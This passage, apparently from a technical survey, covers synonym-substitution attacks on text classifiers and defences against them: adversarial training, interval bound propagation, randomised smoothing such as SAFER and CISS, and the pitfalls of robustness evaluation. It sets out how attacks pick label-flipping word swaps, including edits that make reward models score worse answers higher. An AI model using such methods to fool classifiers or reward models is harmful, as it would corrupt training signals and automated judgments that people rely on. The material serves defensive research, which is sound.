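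An attack can succeed even if it replaces the least important words first. Li and colleagues tested this on MNLI sentence pairs, where BERT's clean accuracy was 85.1%. Accuracy fell to 7.9% when they replaced the most important words first, 20.2% when they used a random order, and 27.2% when they started with the least important. The altered sentences averaged only about 11 words, so the program could soon reach important words in any order. Another possible reason is that a word with no influence of its own can have a synonym with a strong spurious weight, as "film" does in the Spielberg review. Protecting only the top-ranked words would not prevent such substitutions.

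## Training and certifying classifiers against synonym substitution

A defence has to cover every word in a text, not only the most important ones. Synonym substitution usually permits too many texts to check one by one, but for a classifier that adds up word weights, a short calculation finds the worst text.

### The exact worst case for additive classifiers

Take the positive text "Wonderful long Spielberg film" and the invented weights from earlier, and suppose that the attacker may use these words:

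| Position | Permitted words and their weights | Original | Lowest | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "wonderful" 2.0, "fantastic" 1.6, "marvellous" 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | "long" −0.8, "lengthy" −1.1 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | "Spielberg" 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | "film" 0, "movie" 0.1, "flick" −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum | | 2.4 | −0.5 | 2.9 |

A word's weight in an additive classifier doesn't depend on its neighbours, so the attacker can pick the worst word at each position separately. The lowest possible sum is therefore a sum of minima:

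min over x′ in S(x) of s(x′) = Σ_i min over w in Syn(x_i) of θ_w

Here the sum of minima is −0.5, so the classifier labels "Marvellous lengthy Spielberg flick" negative. The calculation takes nine weight lookups instead of tests on 18 texts. For a 200-word review with nine choices per position, it takes 1,800 lookups instead of 9^200 tests. The result is also exact, because if the sum is positive, no permitted text changes the label, and if it is negative, the text built from the lowest-weight words does. For a negative review, the formula uses maxima instead.

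If the attacker may change only *R* words, the worst case combines the *R* largest drops in the sum. The largest drop lowers the sum from 2.4 to 0.4, and the two largest together lower it to −0.2, so this text is provably safe against one substitution but not two.

A text is safe when its original sum exceeds the total drop, and the drops are small when synonyms have similar weights. Giving all synonyms the same weight would eliminate the drops, but chains of synonyms can connect words with opposite meanings. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its permitted substitutes, and those to theirs, and found that 19,122 words fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Training therefore has to compromise between giving synonyms similar weights and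 distinguishing words with opposite meanings.

In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so adding up the minimum for each word no longer gives the worst case. Developers can either search for a harmful text and train on it, or calculate a pessimistic bound that covers all permitted texts.

### Training on attacked texts and perturbed embeddings

The simplest defence is to add reworded copies of the training texts, with their original labels, to the training set. When Jia and colleagues added four random rewordings of each film review, a convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%. Adding as many as 64 copies of each review did not make the network highly robust. The median review had 10^31 permitted versions, so random copies seldom include the ones that fool the network.

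Adversarial training replaces the random copies with the worst version of each text, so it minimises the worst-rewording loss defined earlier. The worst version changes as the classifier learns, so the program has to search for it again at every step. This takes too long with an attack that needs hundreds of queries per text.

A faster method perturbs the word embeddings. These can change continuously, so the gradient of the loss gives the small shift to all positions at once that most increases the loss. If *g* is the gradient and the shift has length at most *ε*, the worst shift is approximately *εg*/‖*g*‖.

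This method is weak because a ball of radius *ε* does not match the positions of real synonyms. A small ball leaves some of them out, and a large one also contains unrelated words. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that the method raised the accuracy of an LSTM, an older network that reads words in sequence, from 1.0% to only 20.1% under the genetic attack.

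### Convex-hull training

Dong and colleagues instead let the perturbed vector at each position be any mixture of the permitted synonyms' vectors:

v̂_i = Σ_j w_ij · v(synonym j of word i), with w_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_ij = 1

These mixtures form the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the synonyms. If three synonyms lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hull is a triangle with half the area of the smallest box around them. For an additive classifier, the lowest score in the hull always belongs to a real word, because a weighted average of scores cannot be lower than the lowest score. Using the hull therefore gives the same worst-case score as checking the synonyms themselves.

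Training repeats four steps:

1. Assign mixing weights to the synonyms at every position.
2. Adjust these weights by gradient ascent so that the classifier's prediction for the mixed text moves as far as possible from its prediction for the original.
3. During this search, penalise the entropy of the weights, which favours mixtures close to a single synonym. An attacker cannot write a word that is half "wonderful" and half "marvellous".
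4. Update the classifier to label the original correctly and to give the mixed text a similar prediction.

The last step also updates the word vectors of all the synonyms in the mixture. These vectors are useful by themselves. An LSTM initialized with them and then trained normally reached 73.4% accuracy under attack.

With the full method, the LSTM classified 79.0% of film reviews correctly under the genetic attack and 77.1% under PWWS. In one comparison, accuracy under PWWS was 61.6% without the entropy penalty and 75.7% with a moderate penalty. But gradient ascent can miss the worst mixture, so a good result does not prove that no harmful rewording exists.

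### What adversarial training achieves on newer models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one attack also protects against others. They studied retrievers and rerankers, which find and order search results, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. All three score texts instead of labelling them. An attack on a reward model succeeded if edits to a worse answer made it score higher than the better one.

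The attacker could make up to 512 edits and tested up to 256 candidates for each. The table gives results for a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. The average number of edits counts each failed attack as 512 edits. Context-based swaps take replacements from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack does. They come closest to synonym substitution, though they can change the meaning.

| Trained against | Average edits, gradient-guided swaps | Average edits, context-based swaps | Success of context-based swaps | Success of inserted sentences |
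|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.8 | 48.6 | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 258 | 76.2 | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 123 | 65.8 | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Paraphrases | 118 | 61.3 | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Inserted text | 142 | 73.5 | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Four methods combined | 272 | 83.1 | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training made context-based swaps take more work but rarely stopped them. The combined method, which left out paraphrases, raised the average number of edits by 71%, which could matter more against an attacker with a strict limit. Training against one kind of swap also helped protect against another, but it did little against inserted sentences. For the reranker, it slightly raised their success rate, from 21.1% to 21.8%.

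Training the reranker to give paraphrases similar scores did not help it at all against context-based swaps. This may be because ordinary paraphrases, like random synonym swaps, seldom contain the wording that exploits a particular model's weakness.

The training did little harm to performance on standard benchmarks. With the combined method, average scores rose for the retriever and the reranker and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model.

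### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a proof instead of a search result. Jia and colleagues first draw a box around the vectors of each word's permitted synonyms, from the lowest value *l* to the highest value *u* in every coordinate. The program then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every number the network could produce.

Suppose a unit in the network computes Σ_j a_j z_j + b, and each *z_j* lies between *l_j* and *u_j*. To find the unit's lowest possible value, set *z_j* to *l_j* where *a_j* is positive and to *u_j* where *a_j* is negative. This is the same sum of minima as before, taken over coordinates instead of words. If the correct label still scores highest at the least favourable end of the final range, no permitted substitution can change the prediction.

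If the correct label does not have the highest score there, the text may still be safe, because the ranges can be too wide. Suppose two synonyms have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the classifier adds the two coordinates. Both words score 2, so swapping them does not change the score. But the box around these vectors also contains (0, 0), so IBP can guarantee only a score of at least 0.

The error grows with depth because IBP does not track how numbers within a layer depend on each other. Suppose *x₁* and *x₂* each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y₁* = *x₁* + *x₂* and *y₂* = *x₁* − *x₂*, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. Since *y₁* + *y₂* = 2*x₁*, the true range is −2 to 2, but IBP treats *y₁* and *y₂* as independent and gives −4 to 4. After two such layers, the computed range is twice as wide as the true range, and after 24 it is 4,096 times as wide.

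Training can counteract this. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the IBP upper bound on the worst-case loss, and they gradually enlarged the boxes. They also trained a layer that transforms each word's vector before the program draws the boxes, so that synonyms fit into smaller ones. Without this layer, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the development data.

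Their attacker could replace every word with any of its eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, subject to a distance limit and a language-model filter. They determined the permitted substitutes from the original text, so one substitution could not make others available. The figures are percentages of 1,000 film reviews.

| Network and training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
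|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Convolutional, random rewordings added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Convolutional, IBP | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| LSTM, IBP | 64.7 | 63.0 |

The convolutional network with IBP training classifies between 74.2% and 75.0% of reviews correctly under every permitted substitution. IBP training lowered its clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, whereas the genetic attack took more than three hours.

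### Randomised smoothing over synonyms

IBP needs access to every layer and becomes useless for a deep model such as BERT. SAFER, by Ye and colleagues, avoids both problems by certifying a vote among many random rewordings of a text. The method creates each rewording by replacing every word with a random word from a set of related words, then classifies the rewordings and returns the most common answer.

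The proof depends on how much these sets overlap. Suppose the set for "film" contains 100 words and shares at least 98 of them with the set for each of its synonyms. Then at least 98% of the random choices for "film" remain possible, with the same probability, after an attacker replaces it. If *q_i* is the smallest overlap for word *i*, an attack can change the share of votes for any label by at most

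Q = 1 − Π_i q_i

where the product covers the *R* words with the least overlap. Suppose ten words have an overlap of 0.98 and the rest have complete overlap. Then *Q* is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. If 75% of the votes go to the correct label, at least 57% still will after any permitted attack, so with two labels the answer is safe. With 50 such words, *Q* rises to 0.64 and even a unanimous vote proves nothing.

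Ye and colleagues therefore made the sets overlap as much as possible. They linked synonyms into chains. All words in a chain of at most 100 words shared the whole chain as their set, while each word in a longer chain got its 100 nearest words. With a convolutional network, sets of up to 20 words gave 65.6% certified accuracy on film reviews, and sets of up to 100 gave 81.2%. Sets of up to 1,000 lowered it to 65.1%, because replacing words with such loosely related ones destroyed too much of the meaning. The program estimates the vote from a sample, so each certificate holds only with high probability.

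With BERT, certified accuracy reached 87.35%. The guarantee covers only substitutions between words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in a counter-fitted embedding, and the TextFooler attack draws on a wider range of words. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* reports that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 10.3% without any defence and 9.5% with SAFER. With convex-hull training, accuracy was still only 19.4%.

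SAFER also says nothing about added, deleted or reordered words. *Text-CRS* (2023) extends smoothing to those changes, for which SAFER's certified accuracy is zero.

More recent work applies smoothing to large language models. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, hide a random selection of words, fill the gaps with synonyms, discard rewordings that stray from the main cluster of meanings, and let the model vote on the rest. The aim is to certify a number of changed words without a fixed synonym list. If a text has *n* words, *s* of them stay visible and an attacker has changed *d*, the chance that at least one changed word is visible is

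Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. With 2 of 20 words visible and three changed, this is 28%. A 90% majority would then remain at 62% or more.

The argument works if a hidden word has no effect on the vote. But CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so a word an attacker planted can still influence the text the model reads. The formula alone therefore does not establish the guarantee. CluCERT also multiplies Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how stable the filling is, which makes the certificates even larger.

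### Growth bounds

Another way to certify a network is to limit how steeply its output can change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization* uses a growth bound matrix *M*. Each entry *M_ij* is an upper bound on the slope of output *i* with respect to input *j* anywhere in the permitted region. If a substitution shifts input *j* by *δ_j*, output *i* can change by at most Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|. Training adds the entries of *M* to the loss to keep the slopes small.

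Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also penalise curvature, the rate at which the slopes themselves change. With *T_ijk* as an upper limit on the second derivatives, their bound on the change in output *i* is

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j,k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

For any given network, the new bound is looser than the old one because it adds a positive term to a bound that was already valid, though they describe it as a tighter guarantee. If the slope is at most 2, the curvature at most 1 and the shift 0.5, the old bound is 1 and the new one is 1.125. Penalising curvature may still help training find a more robust network.

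Bouri and colleagues defined a word's synonyms as the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5 in an ordinary embedding. They report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics, 23.4 points more than the earlier method. Despite its name, this figure is the share of initially correctly classified texts that survived one particular attack. The paper doesn't report the share of texts for which robustness was proved.

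Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the new method classified about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The earlier method's figure was 67.3%, and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization* describes its test texts as a random sample, with no mention of removing misclassified texts first. If that description is right, the new method did about 10 points worse. The film-review results also suggest that the new method's accuracy under attack excludes texts it misclassified before the attack. Its accuracy on those reviews is 79.4% without an attack and 92.3% under one, which would be impossible if both figures counted all texts.

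### Smoothing as a causal intervention

All these defences treat causal and spurious words alike. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence with an explicit causal justification, called Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing (CISS). In its causal graph, a text's content *C* and a confounder *N*, such as the writer's style, both influence the text's wording *X* and label *Y*. For example, professional critics may use more jargon and also give harsher verdicts. A classifier then learns to treat jargon as a sign of a negative review, and an attacker can exploit this by adding jargon to a positive review.

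Ordinary training estimates the probability of a label given the text, which includes what the text reveals about the writer:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n | x) dn

The backdoor formula from causal inference replaces *p*(*n* | *x*) with the overall distribution of *N*:

p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn

The expression do(*x*) means that someone sets the text from outside, which cuts the link from *N* to *X*. Suppose a mixed review full of jargon has a 30% chance of being positive if a professional wrote it and a 70% chance if an amateur did. If the jargon makes it 90% likely that the author is a professional, the ordinary probability of a positive label is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%. If 20% of reviewers are professionals, the backdoor formula gives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62%, which changes the predicted label from negative to positive.

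Zhao and colleagues noticed that randomised smoothing also averages predictions over a random variable. CISS uses a shallow convolutional encoder to turn the text *x* into a list of numbers *s*(*x*), adds Gaussian noise *n* with standard deviation *σ*, and labels the result with a BERT classifier *f*. The final prediction averages *f*(*s*(*x*) + *n*) over many draws of the noise. They interpret the noise as the confounder and the average as the backdoor formula.

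The certificate compares two distances. The first is how far *s*(*x*) can move without changing the averaged prediction:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here *p_A* and *p_B* are the average probabilities of the two leading labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 1, *p_A* = 0.95 and *p_B* = 0.05, *R* is 1.64. The second distance, *R̂*, is the furthest that permitted synonyms could move *s*(*x*), and IBP supplies an upper bound on it. If *R̂* is no greater than *R*, no permitted substitution can change the prediction. Training adds a penalty whenever *R̂* comes too close to *R*. IBP has to cover only the shallow encoder, so its bounds stay usable even though BERT is the classifier.

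CISS certified 76.45% of IMDB film reviews, 7.2 points more than SAFER, the next best method. It certified 90.58% of Yelp reviews, 6.8 points more than IBP. Each certificate holds with at least 99.9% confidence. Certifying the 25,000 film reviews took about 12 hours on one graphics processor because the program drew 30,000 noise samples per review.

All methods in this comparison used Jia and colleagues' synonym table without the language-model filter. The table below shows how much certified accuracy on film reviews depends on which synonyms are allowed.

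| Method and classifier | Permitted synonyms | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, convolutional | Eight nearest, filtered | 74.2% | Jia and colleagues |
| IBP, convolutional | Similarity of at least 0.8 | 79.7% | Ye and colleagues |
| SAFER, BERT | Similarity of at least 0.8 | 87.4% | Ye and colleagues |
| IBP, convolutional | Eight nearest, unfiltered | 68.6% | Zhao and colleagues |
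| SAFER, BERT | Eight nearest, unfiltered | 69.2% | Zhao and colleagues |
| CISS, BERT | Eight nearest, unfiltered | 76.5% | Zhao and colleagues |

### Whether CISS removes confounding

CISS is a real advance in certification, but the causal explanation for it does not hold up. A confounder has to be related to both the text and the label. The program draws its noise from a random number generator, independently of both. For such a variable, *p*(*y* | *x*, *n*) equals *p*(*y* | *x*), and the backdoor formula reduces to

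∫ p(y | x) p(n) dn = p(y | x)

This is the ordinary prediction, which still includes the spurious correlation. In practice, the classifier receives only the sum *s*(*x*) + *n*, so the noise also blurs the prediction. It blurs both praise and jargon, by an amount that depends on how far apart the encoder places them. To adjust for the style of real reviewers, a program would need to measure or infer that style.

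The experiments with different noise levels support this objection. Certified accuracy on Yelp stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as *σ* varied from 0.5 to 4. If the noise represented the spread of writing styles, *σ* would describe reviewers, and a wrong value should distort the adjustment. Zhao and colleagues explain that the encoder adapts to the noise during training. This is convenient for developers, but it means the noise level carries no information about any confounder.

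The proof of the guarantee doesn't use the causal graph either. It shows that Gaussian smoothing keeps the answer fixed within a distance *R* and that no permitted synonym moves the encoded text further than *R̂*. Both steps would still hold if the graph were wrong or if *N* did not exist.

Zhao and colleagues also tested CISS against attacks it had not been trained on, which combined synonym substitution with changes to syntax or with added and deleted words. CISS kept 80.7% and 83.1% accuracy on Yelp, while IBP kept 73.7% and 75.3%. They attribute CISS's higher accuracy to the removal of further confounders, but smoothing could produce the same result by making the classifier less sensitive to any small change in the encoded text. Reversing the correlation between style and label and measuring accuracy on the new data would test the causal claim, but none of their experiments did this.

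The causal vocabulary describes the goal better than the method. A certified text meets Veitch and colleagues' condition for counterfactual invariance to the choice of synonym, but only for words in the synonym table. A director's name with no listed synonyms adds nothing to *R̂*, so CISS could certify a classifier that relies on "Spielberg" to recognise a good review.

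## Measuring a gain in robustness

SAFER certified 87% of film reviews with one list of permitted synonyms and 69% with another. Accuracy under attack also depends on the permitted synonyms, as well as on how long the attacker searches and what the classifier's output reveals. If a defence appears to raise accuracy under attack from 20% to 50%, the classifier may have improved, or the attack may have become less effective.

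### Whether the altered texts keep their label

Every figure for accuracy under attack assumes that the altered text still deserves its original label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give an example where this fails. TextFooler attacked BERT with a film-review sentence:

- Original: "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride."
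- Altered: the film is now "baffling" instead of "riveting", and the "romantic ride" is a "sappy motorbike".

BERT labelled the original positive and the altered version negative. "Riveting" is praise and "baffling" is usually a complaint, so most readers would probably choose the same labels. The attack still counts as a success because the program compares BERT's label for the altered version with the original sentence's label. A defence that made BERT label both sentences positive would raise accuracy under attack but make the classifier worse.

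Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right before an attack and 300 after it. If 30% of the 600 successful attacks changed the correct label, then 180 of the apparent errors are not errors. The attacker might have fooled the classifier on some of those 180 texts with better synonyms, so accuracy under a valid attack is between 30% and 48%.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and the genetic attack's texts averaged 2.70. The researchers then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits: they raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between sentences, and rejected changes that a grammar checker flagged.

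| Texts | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, tighter limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

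Removing the limit on word similarity had the largest effect, raising success on film-review sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence limit instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

The tighter limits probably understate the danger, since they also exclude good substitutes. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some substitutions with much lower similarity scores. The limits also let some bad substitutes through. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, introduced an average of 4.4 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 grammatical news texts, and the same grammar checker detected only one error per text on average. They observed that many of the stricter attack's substitutions were wrong verb forms of this kind.

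Chiang and Lee also examined where the bad substitutes come from. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" is a synonym. "Urge" is a synonym only in another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news texts, 20% were replaced with a synonym in the right sense and 75% with a synonym in the wrong sense. Counter-fitted embeddings did worse. Of the 30 words nearest to the original word, an average of 0.2 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.0 were synonyms in a wrong sense. This standard is strict because it counts only synonyms listed in WordNet.

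A sentence-similarity filter did not help much either. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the similarity score fell about as much as it did with synonyms.

### Meaning and label are different tests

Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks fail to preserve meaning, based on ratings of single substitutions. People at least somewhat agreed that the meaning survived in 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. The researchers counted an attack as valid only if all its substitutions were. If an attack changes three words and each substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, the chance that all three are valid is 0.24³, or 1.4%. This calculation wrongly assumes that the substitutions are independent.

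The wording of the question also matters. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people asked whether two long texts are "similar" will overlook a few changed words, so they highlighted each change and asked whether it preserved the meaning.

A sentiment classifier has to get only the label right, and labels survive more often than exact meanings. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed reviews altered by nine attacks to 378 people, who did not see the originals alongside. They gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones. The results varied widely by attack:

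| Attack | Altered texts that people labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% |

People scored close to chance on BAE's texts, so a classifier's apparent failures on them may not be errors. Their score on TextFooler's texts did not differ significantly from their score on unaltered texts. TextFooler's substitutions often change the exact meaning, but on sentiment tasks most of its successes appear to be real classifier errors.

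Replacing even one word with a synonym can change the sentiment readers see in a text. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators saw the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap in 85% of original examples and in 71% of nearby texts that a search had constructed to be vulnerable to the swap.

Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge texts from five label-only attacks on BERT. On film-review sentences, it labelled 91.5% of the originals correctly but only 61% to 66% of the altered versions. On the longer Yelp reviews, it labelled 98.4% of the originals and 92% to 95% of the altered versions correctly, perhaps because a long review contains other evidence of the writer's opinion. A substitution can also mislead the judge model, which would make valid texts look invalid. But ten volunteers labelled only 63% to 70% of altered film-review sentences correctly, though these came from attacks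 with twice as many queries. The low figures on short sentences therefore seem to be due more to damaged texts than to a weakness in GPT-4o.

### Comparing attacks and defences on equal terms

In the earlier comparison of attacks on BERT, the genetic search did worst, but it also had the narrowest choice of synonyms. To separate the effect of the search method from that of the substitution rules, Morris and colleagues ran the genetic search and TextFooler's greedy search under the same rules on film-review sentences. With TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and the greedy search on 91.1%. With the tighter rules, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search was therefore slightly better, though it used more than 40 times as many queries, and TextFooler's earlier lead came from its looser rules.

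Comparisons of defences have the same problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences on BERT under common limits:

- at most 50 synonyms for each word;
- changes to at most 30% of the words in a news text or 10% in a film review;
- a sentence similarity of at least 0.84;
- at most 50 queries for each word in the text.

Defenders had to build their synonym lists from a different embedding than the attackers used, because a real attacker doesn't have to reveal a list. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of the methods under attack. FreeLB trains on slightly perturbed word embeddings. FreeLB++, the researchers' own variant, searches longer for perturbations and doesn't limit their size. RanMASK averages predictions over copies of the text with random words masked.

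| Defence | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Film reviews, TextFooler | Film reviews, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added to training | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| Convex-hull training | 28.2 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

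The ranking of the methods differs sharply from what the original papers suggested. Dong and colleagues found that convex-hull training worked far better than ordinary training on perturbed embeddings, but here FreeLB, which uses perturbed embeddings, beat convex-hull training in all four columns. Some of the reversal may come from the change of classifier and attack, because Dong and colleagues' figures were for an LSTM under the genetic attack.

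Access to the attacker's synonyms explains another part of the measured gain. When the defenses could use the attacker's synonym list, accuracy on news under TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 39.0% for convex-hull training and from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER. FreeLB uses no list and scores 31.6% in both cases, so the other two methods are well ahead of it only when they use the attacker's list. Without that list, SAFER is about level with FreeLB, and convex-hull training is behind.

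*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* lists 9.5% for SAFER under TextFooler, but the benchmark lists 39.5%. The two sources agree on undefended BERT and convex-hull training, so the lower number may be a copying error, and SAFER probably does help against TextFooler.

Even under equal limits, no defence was best in every column. FreeLB++ came first in three, but RanMASK beat it by almost 8 points on news under BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues took their similarity threshold from TextFooler, whose limits Morris and colleagues had found too loose to ensure that meaning was preserved. So although the comparison is fair to the defences, an unknown share of the altered texts is invalid.

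The query limit alone can greatly change how robust a classifier appears. In Guo and colleagues' tests on Yelp reviews, TextFooler succeeded against the same BERT classifier on 32% of reviews with a limit of 200 queries, 63% with 400 and 80% with 600. The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore 3.4 times as high at the smallest limit as at the largest.

### Reused texts and renewed attacks

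One way to test a defence with less computation is to attack the undefended classifier once, save the altered texts, and test the defended classifier on them. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed how misleading this is in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. They retrained BERT on the same data without adding any defence, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent under TextFooler.

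| BERT model | Film reviews, old texts | Film reviews, new attack | Film-review sentences, old texts | Film-review sentences, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked to create the old texts | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Second seed | 76.6 | 1.6 | 45.4 | 3.5 |
| Third seed | 76.2 | 2.5 | 45.8 | 3.0 |

Retraining with a new random seed seems to raise accuracy by 73 points on the film reviews altered to fool the first model, but running the attack again on each retrained model shows no gain. The attack program had chosen synonyms that exploited the first model's weights, and the other models had different weaknesses.

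Several papers, including the one that introduced PWWS, had nonetheless reused old attacked texts. Some did not specify which method they had used, so Si and colleagues had to ask by email. When they added attacked texts to BERT's training set, the model did well on the old ones, but its accuracy on film reviews under a new TextFooler attack rose only from 1.6% to 3.1%.

### When the search stalls

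A renewed attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If substitutions hardly change the probability of the correct label, TextFooler can't use that probability to choose among them.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect by dividing a classifier's scores by a number called the temperature, *T*, before converting them to probabilities. With two labels and a score difference *s*, this gives

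P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

Changing *T* never changes the classifier's answer, because *s* keeps its sign, but it can stop an attack from finding an error. In the Spielberg review from the TextFooler example, the program first replaces "wonderful" with "marvellous", which lowers the probability from 92% to 60%, and then changes the answer by replacing "film" with "flick". At *T* = 0.01, the computer rounds both probabilities to exactly 1, so the program detects no drop and keeps "wonderful". Replacing only "film" gives a sum of 1.8, which is still positive, so the attack fails even though making both replacements would still change the answer.

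The researchers tested DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on film-review sentences. "Rescaled" means that the attacker chose a temperature that gave sensible probabilities, used them to search for texts, and then tried those texts on the unmodified classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy under TextFooler | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | – |
| Ordinary training, very low temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% |
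| DDi adversarial training | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| Convex-hull training with normalised gradients | 54.3% | 15.1% |

Only the second classifier was a deliberate trick. A step that fixes the size of the gradients had accidentally made the last two extremely confident. Rescaling removed almost all of the gain.

A tester can detect the problem as follows:

1. Compare average confidence with clean accuracy. The DDi classifier was 99.97% confident on average but right only 87.9% of the time.
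2. On separate labelled texts, find the temperature that minimises the average of −log P(correct label), and repeat the attack with it.
3. If the probabilities are almost equal instead of extreme, try several temperatures and keep the one that makes the attack most successful. Step 2 did not work well in this case.
4. Run a label-only attack as a further check, since it makes no use of the probabilities.

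A real gain remains after these checks. Raina and colleagues also used a high temperature during training, which pushes the scores for different labels further apart. After rescaling, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the same training at a normal temperature.

Voting can stall a search in a similar way. Suppose SAFER classifies 100 random rewordings of a review, and each gets a 70% probability of being positive. If a substitution lowers every probability to 60%, the average falls by 10 points, but the vote remains 100 to 0. An attacker who sees only the vote shares can't tell that the substitution had any effect. In the 2021 benchmark, SAFER's accuracy on news under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged scores and 78.6% when it counted votes, though clean accuracy was the same for both. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the harder search and recommend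 averaging for comparisons. Their table above uses averaged scores.

Randomness in a classifier also makes robustness harder to measure, because a substitution may seem to work only through a lucky draw. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an image classifier that mixed each input with random other images. Its accuracy was 63.4% under an attack that ignored the mixing. When the attacker included the mixing in the search and used as many random samples as the defence, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% without the defence. Testers of a text classifier that uses randomness should likewise average its output over many draws at each step of the attack, then check whether more draws make the attack stronger.

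Testing on random rewordings can miss errors that a search would find. Yang and colleagues distinguish finding one rewording that causes an error, proving that none exists, and estimating what share of the permitted rewordings cause errors. The share is easy to estimate, since testing 738 random rewordings of a text gives it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Attacks caused BERT to misclassify about 90% of film reviews, yet for more than 90% of reviews, BERT classified over 90% of random rewordings correctly.

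### Worst-group accuracy and edited test sets

Worst-group accuracy, a measure of reliance on spurious words, covers only the features used to form the groups. If a developer divides film reviews by whether they contain a negation, a classifier can do equally well in every group and still rely on the word "Spielberg".

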